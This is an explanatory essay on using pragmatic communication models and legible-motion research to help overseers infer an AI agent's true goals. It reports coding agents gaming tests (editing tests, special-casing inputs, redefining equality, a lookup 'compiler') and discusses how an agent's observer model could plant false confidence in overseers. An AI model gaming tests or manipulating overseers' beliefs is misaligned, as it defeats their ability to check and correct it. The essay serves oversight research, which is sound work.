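# Can Pragmatic Models of Communication Make AI Agents' Behavior Legible to Overseers?

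## What does it mean to read an agent's actions as messages?

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey more than their words literally state. Listeners infer much of this extra meaning by asking why a speaker chose these words over the alternatives, and cognitive scientists have modeled this reasoning with a family of probability models. With some changes, the models also apply to behavior, since an observer can ask why an agent took one step and not another. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are an obvious place to try them. An agent that can predict how its steps will look to an observer might be able to choose steps that show what it is trying to do.

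Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to make a failing test pass. (A test runs one piece of a program and checks the result.) The agent edits some files and the test passes. The developer is the overseer, meaning the person or system that watches an agent and can approve, correct or stop it. She has to decide whether the agent fixed the bug or only got the test to pass. She can't tell from the passing test, because she would see it either way.

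Experiments support this worry. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5, among the strongest models of 2025, passed 76% of one set. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the exact test input, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. Newer models may do this more or less often, but the overseer's difficulty does not depend on the rate. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tests for single features and held back tests that combine those features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests and often far fewer of the hidden ones, and one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the answers to the tests. The paper counts the whole gap as gaming, which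 seems too quick, because weaker models showed larger gaps and a weak programmer who means well will also write features that fail to work together. An overseer could not distinguish gaming from lack of skill using the test results alone.

The overseer can also look at what the agent did along the way. Suppose that besides changing the source code, it wrote a second test that nobody had asked for, which runs the same function on a different input. Such a test is more useful to an agent that is repairing the bug than to one that is gaming the first test, so the overseer may treat it as evidence of a real repair. Or she may suppose that the agent wrote the test to show her what it was doing. These two inferences support different degrees of confidence.

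### Clues and messages

Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) begins by distinguishing two senses of the word "mean." In the natural sense, spots can mean measles without anybody meaning anything by them, and if they do mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but they can mean this even if the conductor is mistaken and the bus isn't full. Grice calls this second kind of meaning "nonnatural," and it depends on somebody's intention.

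According to Grice, a person means something by an act roughly when he intends it to produce an effect in an audience by means of the audience's recognizing that intention. Trying to make someone believe something is not enough. A man who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he doesn't tell the detective anything. It is also not enough for the audience to notice the intention, because the effect may not depend on their noticing it. Compare showing Mr. X a photograph of his wife with another man and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would have the same effect if he had found it by accident, but the drawing will persuade him of very little unless he thinks the artist wants to inform him and isn't just doodling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver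 who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognize that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognizes her intention. She uses no words, and the flash is evidence about his lights only because she is using it to inform him.

An added test can work in both ways at once. As a clue to the agent's aim it would carry some weight even if the agent had no thought of an audience, just as the photograph would. Any weight beyond that comes from the supposition that the agent meant the overseer to read it. An overseer who supposes this is trusting the agent, whereas someone who finds a photograph need not trust anyone. (The handkerchief is the case to worry about, since an agent that pretends will also leave clues.)

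A listener who assumes that a speaker means to be understood can infer things the speaker never said. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called these implicatures. Suppose a driver says he is low on gas, and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The passer-by has not said that the station is open, but the remark would be pointless if it were closed. The passer-by could add that he doesn't know whether it is open without contradicting himself, which suggests that "open" was never part of what his words meant. Coding agents produce implicatures too. If a developer asks for a bug fix and the agent reports only that the failing test now passes, she may well wonder why it didn't say the bug was fixed.

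Such inferences rest on what Grice called the Cooperative Principle, the assumption that a speaker contributes what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He grouped its maxims into four categories. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (Quantity), say what is true and adequately supported (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner). He thought similar expectations applied to actions other than talk. For example, if a car repair needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, rather than two or six. His counterpart of Manner for actions is "I expect a partner to make it clear what contribution he is making", which is roughly what an overseer would like from an agent.

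The word "cooperative" is easy to misunderstand here. Davies (2000) argues that the literature tends to confuse the technical term with the everyday notion of cooperation, and that the idea is peripheral to Grice's thought, in which the rationality of human action is a recurring theme. Grice himself allowed that two people mending a car may each want to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. So an overseer can read an agent's acts as contributions to a joint task without assuming that it has good values or shares her aims. She only has to assume that it wants, for the moment, to be understood. She cannot take even that for granted with an AI agent, and Grice noted that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead.

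### Inferring a goal from an action

It is easiest to begin the mathematics with clues, since a watcher can calculate with them without supposing that anybody means anything. Planning starts from a goal and works out actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning runs the other way: the watcher sees the actions and asks which goal would make them sensible. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) states this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

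P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) · P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of the goal once the watcher has seen the action. P(goal), the prior, is the probability she gave the goal beforehand, and P(action | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act in this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". She calculates the right-hand side for every goal she is considering, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. To estimate P(action | goal), she imagines how an agent with that goal would plan, and gives a higher probability to actions that serve the goal better.

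Suppose the overseer starts out thinking that the coding agent is equally likely to repair the bug or game the test. The agent either edits only the source code or also adds a second test. If it is repairing the bug, it edits only the source with probability 0.7 and also adds the second test with probability 0.3. If it is gaming the test, it does so with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. When the overseer sees an added test, she gives repair a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. When she sees only a source edit, she gives it 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44, so a missing test counts slightly against the agent. An overseer who reasons this way is a *literal observer*, meaning that she assumes the agent is only doing its task.

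### The Rational Speech Act model

Accounting for the intention to be understood requires a model of speakers. The best known is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes it as replacing Grice's maxims with a single principle about useful choices. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets it out in three layers.

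The bottom layer is a literal listener, who hears an utterance u and believes what it literally states. With s for a possible state of the world,

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)

where ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is not. The literal listener strikes out the states in which u is false and otherwise keeps her prior.

Next comes a speaker, who knows the true state and picks an utterance by imagining what the literal listener would make of it:

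S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The logarithm rises with the probability that the listener would assign to the true state after hearing the utterance, and C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length. The rationality parameter α controls how strongly the speaker favors more useful utterances. At α = 0 he picks at random, and as α grows he comes closer to always picking the most useful one.

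The top layer is the pragmatic listener, who reasons about that speaker:

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) · P(s)

This is Bayes' rule again. The pragmatic listener is doing inverse planning on someone whose goal is to be understood.

Scontras and colleagues work through a case with three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use only one word. A literal listener who hears "blue" assigns the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each. But "circle" fits only the blue circle, so at α = 1 a speaker who means that object says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. No single word picks out the blue square, because "square" also fits the green one, so a speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore assigns the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6, which quantifies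 the implicature that the speaker means the square.

People reason roughly like this, at least in simple games. In one set of experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants spread $100 of bets over the possible answers, and their average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Adding further layers seems to help little. In most studies participants performed at chance when a game needed deeper reasoning, although about 15% showed signs of it in one more complex set-up. RSA mainly captures what listeners assume about speakers. Real speakers are under time pressure and often say more than the game requires.

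In the speaker's formula, the state inside the logarithm is the true one, so the speaker gains only when the listener comes to believe the truth. The model therefore assumes honesty and does not explain it, which matters a great deal for oversight.

### Actions in place of words

These formulas need one substantial change before they can apply to actions, because most actions lack the conventional meaning that ⟦u⟧ records for words. Developers can sometimes give an action such a meaning. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a fixed phrase if they found an error in the task, which would end the run and call for a human. With this instruction, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. But adding a test or renaming a file has no such agreed meaning.

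Inverse planning can stand in for the missing dictionary. The literal observer takes the place of the literal listener, and with g for the agent's goal and a for its action, the layers become:

L₀(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) · P(g)

S₁(a | g) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(g | a) − C(a)])

L₁(g | a) ∝ S₁(a | g) · P(g)

An agent that chooses by the middle line needs an *observer model*, a model of what a watcher will infer from its behavior. The last line describes a *pragmatic observer*, who assumes the agent chose its actions partly to be understood.

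Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*. A designer knows which of several identical-looking keys opens which door and lays the keys out on trays. A second player has to work out from the layout what each key opens. In the efficiency model, the designer puts each key where the walk is shortest. In the pragmatic model, the designer also considers how well the player can tell from the placement which door the key opens. In one layout, a key lies equally far from doors 1 and 2. People still favored door 2, as does the pragmatic model, because a helpful designer with a key to door 1 would have used the trays on the left. The player infers a fact about the doors rather than the designer's goal, but the reasoning has the same form. The pragmatic model matched people's placements much better than the efficiency model did (a correlation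 of 0.95 against 0.32), but it matched the players' guesses only slightly better (0.95 against 0.91).

Software agents can also use a model of their observer. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an agent chooses which steps of its plan to announce by picking the announcement it expects to bring the observer's beliefs closest to its actual plan. On average, the most informative steps were those that directly bring about the goal. Participants in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) were highly effective at interpreting an RSA-based assistant's incomplete alerts in a time-critical task, although there had been some doubt about whether people would make pragmatic inferences about a machine.

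Now return to the invented coding agent. Suppose that it wants its overseer to know its goal, that neither action costs it anything, and that α = 4. Without costs, exp(4 · log L₀) is just L₀ raised to the fourth power. The literal observer would give repair 0.75 on seeing an added test and 0.4375 on seeing only a source edit, so a repairing agent adds the test with probability

0.75⁴ / (0.75⁴ + 0.4375⁴) ≈ 0.90

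where a repairing agent with no thought of its audience did so with probability 0.3. Suppose also that a test-gaming agent is equally candid about its own aim. It will then avoid the test, because the literal observer gives gaming only 0.25 after an added test and 0.5625 after a bare source edit. The same calculation has it adding the test with probability 0.04. A pragmatic observer who sees an added test therefore gives repair 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.04), or 0.96.

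| What the observer assumes | Repairing agent adds test | Gaming agent adds test | Belief in repair if test added | Belief in repair if source edit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is only doing its task (literal) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Agent is choosing to be understood, α = 4 (pragmatic) | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The overseer sees the same test in both rows, so her additional confidence comes entirely from her belief about why the test is there, as with the drawing but not the photograph. How much she gains depends on α. At α = 2 she would reach 0.82, and at α = 1 only 0.67, which is less than the literal observer's 0.75. An agent that tries so loosely to be understood reveals less than one simply doing its job. Researchers can fit α to data on how people or agents behave, as Ying and colleagues did with the parameters of their models, but the value of 4 used here is simply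 a choice.

As the last column shows, a pragmatic observer's belief in repair drops to 0.10 when she sees only a source edit, since a repairing agent that wanted to be understood would nearly always have added the test. But an honest agent that has never considered its audience leaves the test out seven times in ten, so she would wrongly suspect it with some confidence. An overseer can therefore make mistakes even when the agent isn't pretending, by reading messages into the work of an agent that isn't sending any.

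### Three uses of "legible"

Roboticists call behavior legible when an observer can quickly and confidently infer the agent's true goal from it. The second test in the example is an attempt at this. Researchers who train language models more often call an answer legible when a person can check it without much trouble, as with a proof whose steps are short enough to follow. In guidance on managing AI agents, legibility is closer to documentation, with developers expected to present an agent's plans, tool use and reasoning in terms reviewers can understand.

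An agent can have one of these properties without the others. A developer might check a well-organized patch line by line and find it correct without knowing what goal the agent was pursuing when it changed that file. Another agent might make its goal plain with its first edit, then write code that nobody can verify. A complete record of edits and tool calls may be so long that a reviewer learns the agent's goal only after the work is finished, if at all. Pragmatic models bear most directly on goals, so *legibility*, unless qualified, will mean how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the agent's true goal from its behavior.

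An agent with an observer model can raise an overseer's confidence in a true belief from 0.75 to 0.96, and it could use the same model to raise her confidence in a false one. The question is whether building such models into AI agents gives overseers more accurate beliefs and helps them make better decisions about when to approve, correct or stop an agent, or whether it mostly helps agents manage what overseers think.

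## Do people interpret actions the way they interpret sentences?

A pragmatic observer interprets an added test much as a listener interprets a remark. People may not do this. They might act no differently when someone is watching to learn, or they might act differently without anyone noticing. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with small games in which one player moves around a grid while another watches.

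### Doing a task and showing it

A cook making dinner washes her hands after touching raw chicken. If she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure he sees her do it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) modeled and tested this difference in *Showing versus Doing*. On their account, a good demonstration rules out other interpretations. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" could give the examples 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. A random draw of even numbers is equally likely to produce either set, but a pupil who sees the first will probably think the rule is "the number 2."

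In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three marked squares, and the experimenters told them which square held the reward. The Do group earned a bonus for reaching it. The Show group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing only their moves. Players could reach one of the squares by going right and then up, or up and then right. The routes are equally long, but going right first also leads toward a different square, so going up first reveals the goal sooner. Show players took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for Do players, even though reaching the square would have revealed the goal anyway.

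The second experiment used tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or took two points from the player, which makes eight possible sets of rules, and the 58 players knew which set applied. Players in the Do group took the short way to the goal. Players in the Show group wandered over several safe colors and went back and forth where two of them met. They returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the Do group. These detours lost them no points, and the two groups earned about the same.

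The learner in this study was a computer program that used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behavior. The program assumed that the player was only doing the task, but it still recovered the true rules better from the Show players. A literal observer can therefore benefit when an actor tries to be understood, even if the observer doesn't know that the actor is trying.

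### Planning for an observer's beliefs

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, distinguish two kinds of planning. Instrumental planning chooses actions for their effects on the world, and belief-directed planning chooses them for their effects on what an observer believes. An angler who is teaching a friend does both, since he wants to catch a fish and also wants the friend to see how. An earlier paper, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), writes the combination as a reward for each step:

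R_show = R_task + κ · (b_after − b_before)

R_task is the reward the step earns in the task itself. b is the probability that a literal observer assigns to the true rules, before and after the step, and κ is how much the demonstrator cares about that probability. At κ = 0 he simply does the task. Because he plans over many steps, he can take a detour now to influence what the observer believes later. The only belief that earns him reward is belief in the true rules, so this model builds in honesty, as the Rational Speech Act model does.

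When Ho and colleagues fitted these models to the colored-tile game, instrumental planning accounted adequately for the Do players (p = 0.15) but failed badly for the Show players. Belief-directed planning did much better with the Show players, so they were probably not just moving more randomly.

New participants then watched the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged which colors were safe. Some knew only that they would watch a partner. Others also read that the partner "is trying to show you which colors are safe and dangerous." Both groups saw both kinds of demonstration, so the instruction was false for some people.

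Watching a Show demonstration multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.5, and the instruction multiplied them by 1.14. (The paper calls these increases in accuracy, but they come from a logistic regression, which works in odds.) Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 78% of the time with the demonstration, or 73% with the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 100, a Show demonstration raised confidence by 3.3 points and the instruction raised it by 3.6. The instruction thus raised confidence about as much as a better demonstration did but improved accuracy much less, which should worry anyone who plans to tell overseers that an agent is trying to be clear. However, the analysis found no sign that the instruction worked differently when it was false.

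In another game, eighty players had to reach a goal past red tiles, losing ten points for each one they landed on. Green tiles sometimes carried a player two squares instead of one, three times out of four in some rounds and once in four in others. Show players had to convey which kind of round it was. They jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. Few people jump toward a red tile unless they think they will clear it, so a risky jump is very informative to an observer who considers what the player expects. It is no more useful than a safe jump to an observer who only counts how often the green tiles work. The players therefore seem to have expected observers to reason about their intentions.

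Ho and colleagues showed these games to 320 new observers. Show demonstrations again helped, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by a reported 2.31, but telling observers that the player was trying to show them something had no detectable effect (p = 0.90). The researchers suggest that interpretation mattered little because observers had only two answers to choose from. Still, in both games, people gained far more from the demonstrator's effort to show them something than from knowing about that effort.

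Interpretation can matter more when the act is puzzling. *Communication in Action* reanalyzes an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), in which an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block on some paperclips, and the clips stuck to it. The adult either seemed to drop the block and said "Oops!", placed it deliberately without speaking, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored the blocks more and tried more often to pick up clips, while the other two groups did not differ detectably. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. The pragmatic model reproduces the four-year-olds' behavior because putting the block on the clips makes sense as a way of telling the child that such blocks are magnetic, but not as tidying. However, Ho and colleagues built this model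 after the results were known, and the adult used words to signal that a message was coming.

### A glance in place of a word

An implicature depends on what the speaker could have said instead. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, tested whether people reason the same way about gestures, in six online experiments with 231 adults in total. A cartoon animal stands between two tables. One table holds toy A, and the other holds toys A and B. The animal turns to the table with both toys and asks for "a dax" or another invented word. The request alone doesn't identify the dax, but an animal that wanted A could have turned to the table with only A, so it presumably wants B.

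| Experiment | Participants | What the animal did | Chose toy B (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 57 | Turned and asked | 80% |
| | | Pointed and asked | 79% |
| | | Only turned | 81% |
| | | Only pointed | 77% |
| 1B | 44 | The same four, one per participant | 78–80% |
| 2 | 40 | Turned and asked | 67% |
| | | Same, with a barrier hiding the other table | 51% |
| | | Same, but A reached the other table only afterwards | 45% |
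| 3A | 30 | Turned and asked | 75% |
| | | Turned toward a newcomer who said "hi," then asked | 64% |
| 3B | 30 | Turned and asked | 74% |
| | | Turned toward a ringing bell, then asked | 59% |
| 3C | 30 | Turned and asked | 80% |
| | | A tornado spun it round, then it asked | 53% |

In Experiment 1A, participants drew the inference just as often when the animal said nothing. They might have carried it over from the trials with speech, so in Experiment 1B each person saw only one kind of trial, and the results hardly changed. But with 44 people across four conditions, that experiment could not have detected a modest difference. The silent trials also included some language, because a caption asked participants to give the animal the toy it wanted. Participants therefore already knew that the animal was making a request, and only had to infer from the gesture which toy it wanted.

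Experiment 2 varied what the animal knew. If a barrier hid the table with the single toy, or if that toy appeared only after the request, the animal knew of no better way to ask for A. In these cases, participants chose at chance. The same applies to the coding agent from the earlier example, whose overseer became suspicious when it did not add a second test. If the agent didn't know it was allowed to add tests, the overseer can't infer anything from the omission. An overseer needs to know which options an agent was aware of to draw a conclusion from what it left out.

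The last three experiments varied whether the animal turned on purpose. When it turned because a second animal had greeted it (3A), the drop from 75% to 64% was inconclusive. Bohn and Frank suggest that participants may have suspected the newcomer of deliberately drawing attention to that table. The drop was larger when a bell rang (3B), but its interval still just included zero. Only the tornado (3C) gave a clear result, with the inference disappearing. Bohn and Frank also suggest that people may be sensitive to degrees of intention, but that reading relies on comparing small experiments. It is safer to conclude that people stop drawing the inference when the movement is plainly not the animal's own doing.

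People can interpret gestures much as they interpret words, but the two are not interchangeable. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game in which teacher and learner did not always perceive the same things. When their perceptions differed, teaching by language suffered more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. An overseer rarely sees a project exactly as the agent does, which is a reason to look at the agent's actions as well as its reports.

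### Recognizing that an act is a message

In these experiments, the researchers mostly controlled whether participants took an act as a message. Outside the experiments, observers have to work this out themselves. Eye contact and conventions such as waving help, but people also recognize unfamiliar gestures as messages. One explanation is that they use visible inefficiency as a cue, since someone who puts more effort into an action than the task requires may be doing it for an audience.

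Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) refine this idea in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*. People often act inefficiently for ordinary reasons, such as making mistakes, walking around obstacles or changing their minds. Royka and colleagues argue that an act looks communicative when observers can quickly tell that it has no practical goal. They call such acts "rare" because people seldom produce them while pursuing practical goals. Repeating a movement without changing anything is an easy way to make it rare in this sense.

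They tested this in seven studies. In the first, participants watched a dot that represented an anthropologist walking on an island, and rated how likely it was that she was signaling to a helicopter. The researchers approximated rarity by the share of the walk that the shortest route would have saved, and this measure correlated strongly with the ratings (r = 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication, with 30 people in each). In the second study, each retracing of a path raised the rating by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, lakes on both sides of the paths gave the walker a reason to turn where she did, and the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99, although the movements were identical. People were evidently considering why she moved as she did, not just reacting to the odd shape of her route.

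The remaining studies used videos of a woman's hand movements. In one, participants guessed whether somebody else was in the room. When the woman repeated an out-of-place movement, Americans inferred a second person in 95% of trials and the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, in 79%. When she made the ordinary version of the movement, both groups usually judged that she was alone. In a separate task, participants chose which of two videos showed a communicative movement. Americans picked the repeated movement 91% of the time and the Tsimane' 63%, though Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood this task differently.

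Yet an act without any discernible purpose may be a poor message. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) filmed an actress making 30 everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug, with the object in her hand, untouched on the table, or missing. The 30 participants in the analysis rated the movements most communicative when the object was on the table (5.29 out of 7, against 4.23 with the object in her hand and 3.87 with no object). With the object on the table, they could usually tell what the movement was for and that she wasn't achieving it. If the absence of a practical goal were the only cue, the videos with no object should have received the highest ratings. The videos lasted one second each and participants decided for themselves what "communicative" meant, so this is evidence about mime more than about communication in general.

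People also show that an ordinary act is meant as a message by changing how they perform it. *Toward the markerless and automatic analysis of kinematic features* describes an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues (2018) in which participants performed actions such as brushing their hair. Those who believed someone was watching to learn made higher movements and broke them into more parts. New observers used the height of a gesture to judge whether the actor was making it for someone else.

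None of these cues transfers easily to a coding agent. A second test is useful, so by the standard of Royka and colleagues it looks like ordinary work, even if the agent added it purely for the overseer's benefit. They acknowledge that their studies treated practical and communicative goals as exclusive, though many acts have both. An agent could make its messages conspicuous by doing something pointless, but an overseer might well mistake that for a malfunction. Observers of human movement know roughly what normal clumsiness looks like, while overseers have much less experience of how an AI agent goes wrong.

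### When the observer guesses wrong

Observers also differ in how they interpret the same message. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, studied reference games like the one with colored shapes that introduced the Rational Speech Act model. People who were better at logical reasoning or at reasoning about other people's mental states drew more pragmatic inferences, while working memory made no detectable difference. Whether participants read an ambiguous message literally or as an implicature also depended on how competent and cooperative the speaker seemed, and they revised this impression quickly during the game. Mayn also found that the pictures in several earlier studies let people pick the right answer without pragmatic reasoning, so some of the older success rates are probably too high. An agent with a single observer model would misjudge some of its overseers and miss changes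 in how the same overseer interprets it over time.

It would be useful to know whether it is worse to see a message in an act that wasn't meant to communicate or to miss a message that was intended. Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this question with the roles reversed in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, where a robot learns its objective from a person who may or may not be teaching. They proved that in any game where both sides share the same payoff, literal interpretation is more robust to a wrong assumption about the other side. Their experiments with human data supported this result.

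The invented coding agent shows why. Suppose again that repair and gaming are equally likely beforehand, and score the overseer by the squared difference between her belief in repair and the truth (1 for repair, 0 for gaming). Lower is better, and an overseer who ignores the evidence and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. With the probabilities used before, the average scores are:

| How the overseer reads the agent | Agent is only doing its task | Agent is choosing to be understood |
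|---|---|---|
| Literally | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Pragmatically | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Gives each possibility even odds | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The pragmatic overseer does best if she is right about the agent. If she is wrong, she does worse than if she had ignored the evidence, mainly because she wrongly suspects honest agents. A literal overseer never does worse than guessing, and she also benefits when the agent tries to be understood, as the learners did in Ho and colleagues' experiments. In this example, the pragmatic reading is better only if the probability that the agent is showing exceeds about 55%.

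The overseer can remain uncertain about which reading is right. *Communication in Action* includes an uncertain observer, who also infers whether the demonstrator intends to communicate. The bottom row of the table shows a simple version of this. If such an overseer sees an added test, she raises her belief in repair to 0.90 and her belief that the agent is showing from 0.50 to 0.70. If she sees only a source edit, she lowers her belief in repair to 0.30, while the pragmatic overseer would lower hers to 0.10.

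An overseer who doesn't know whether an agent is acting to inform her or just carrying out its task should therefore start from the literal reading. She can give an act extra weight to the extent that she has separate evidence that the agent chose it to inform her, such as its record on earlier tasks where she later learned the truth. She should be most cautious about drawing conclusions from what the agent did not do. Instructing the agent to make its purpose clear would help only if it complied, and telling the overseer about the instruction could raise her confidence more than her accuracy.

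All these scores are based on the assumption that a test-gaming agent doesn't hide its aim. If it adds the test to look like a repairing agent, it will mislead a pragmatic overseer more than a literal one.

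## How does a robot move so that people can tell its goal?

Roboticists have mostly planned motion for a literal observer. They have also often tested the resulting motions on people, so their work is good evidence of how well an observer model works with real observers. The usual test problem is simple. A robot arm reaches for one of two bottles on a table, and a person who wants to take the other bottle needs to know early which one the robot is reaching for.

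### Legible and predictable motion

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa argued in 2013 that being expected and being easy to interpret are separate properties of a robot's motion, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) sets out the argument in full. Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together. People expect its hand to go straight to the bottle, but that path starts out almost exactly like the path to the left-hand bottle, so an observer has to wait to see which one the robot wants. If the hand bends out to the right, she can tell sooner, although someone who already knew the goal would find the detour odd.

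Legibility and predictability depend on inferences in opposite directions. An observer can work out the goal from legible motion, whereas predictable motion is what she would expect if she already knew the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People write a diary in their quick, usual hand, as a friend would expect, but they write more carefully when someone else has to read the note. When the goal is unambiguous, the same motion is both legible and predictable. For example, if two bottles stand at opposite ends of a long table, a hand can go straight to one without a detour to show which bottle it is reaching for.

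### The legibility score

The robot needs an observer model to plan such a detour. Let ξ be a path from the start S, Q the hand's present position, and G a possible goal. The cost C[ξ] represents how inefficient the path would seem to the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that an observer who knows the goal considers cheaper paths exponentially more likely, which gives the score

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

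In the main examples, C is half the squared speed added up over the whole movement, so the most predictable path is a straight line at constant speed.

An observer who doesn't know the goal uses inverse planning. She asks what share of the paths to each goal would begin with the movement she has seen, counting cheap paths more heavily. Approximating each group of paths by its cheapest member gives

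P(G | ξ up to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[ξ up to Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The top of the fraction covers the path so far plus the best way to finish it, and the bottom covers the best path from the start. A goal therefore loses probability if the hand has gone out of its way to reach it.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the observer's belief in the true goal G* over the whole movement, which lasts from time 0 to T:

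Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

With f(t) = T − t, early moments count most. Any path that ends at the bottle eventually reveals the goal, so a robot can make its goal clearer mainly by how it moves at the beginning.

It may not be obvious why a higher score requires a swing away from the other bottle. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the observer is considering, so it drops out when she scales the probabilities to add up to 1. She is left comparing how far the hand still has to go to each bottle. Suppose the hand starts midway between them, the goals are equally likely beforehand, and the movement takes one unit of time. V_G is then half the squared distance to the bottle, and the formula reduces to

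P(right) / P(left) = exp(d · x)

where d is the distance between the bottles and x is how far the hand has moved to the right. Every move to the right raises the odds, even one that carries the hand past its bottle.

The table shows this for bottles two units apart and two units ahead of the hand. The hand curves smoothly to the right before coming back.

| Widest detour from the straight path | Belief in the right-hand bottle halfway through | Legibility score | Cost |
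|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| 1 unit | 0.95 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| 3 units | over 0.99 | 0.94 | 26.5 |

The robot finds such paths by gradient ascent. It starts with the straight line and repeatedly adjusts the path in the direction that raises the score fastest. The optimization produced exaggeration, which animators have long used to make an action clear, even though Dragan and Srinivasa did not program it in.

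Under the formula, a robot has to exaggerate more when the bottles are closer together, because d is smaller and the hand must swing wider to produce the same belief. With three bottles in a row, a robot reaching for the middle one should go straight, because a swing to either side suggests a neighbor. Legibility can also conflict with other things people want. In a simulated scene with an obstacle, the more legible paths ran much closer to it than an observer would expect.

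Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two scores with 432 people online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, and a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong guess earned nothing, and a correct guess earned more the earlier it came. These participants averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference.

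Other participants imagined the path they expected and then rated how well each video matched it. The straight path clearly matched better for the dot, but not for HERB. Five more people were asked how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other bottle, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The cost function described what people expect of a dot, but these five had different ideas about what HERB could do. Overseers' expectations of an unfamiliar AI agent may vary just as much.

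### How far should the robot exaggerate?

The score in the table keeps rising as the detour gets wider. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) proves that in some cases the score never stops rising. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, the gradient at every point on the path points in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one, and it shrinks to zero only at infinity. The optimizer can always raise the score by pushing the path further out, so it can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable.

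In the example, each further unit to the right multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The modeled observer is more confident halfway along the one-unit detour (0.95) than when the hand arrives at the bottle (0.88). A real person who saw the hand move past both bottles would start to wonder whether the robot was broken or had a different goal. The modeled observer can't, because the model includes only two goals and its calculation leaves out how wasteful the path has been so far.

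*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the same score with path length as the cost. Using path length limits how high the odds can go, because a point can be closer to one bottle than to the other by at most the distance between the bottles.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to cap the path's cost, C[ξ] ≤ β. Below the cap, the optimizer works as before. Once the path reaches the cap, the robot can redistribute the detour, for example by bending more at the beginning and less at the end, but it cannot raise the cost further. They call the set of permitted paths a *trust region* because they trust the observer model within it.

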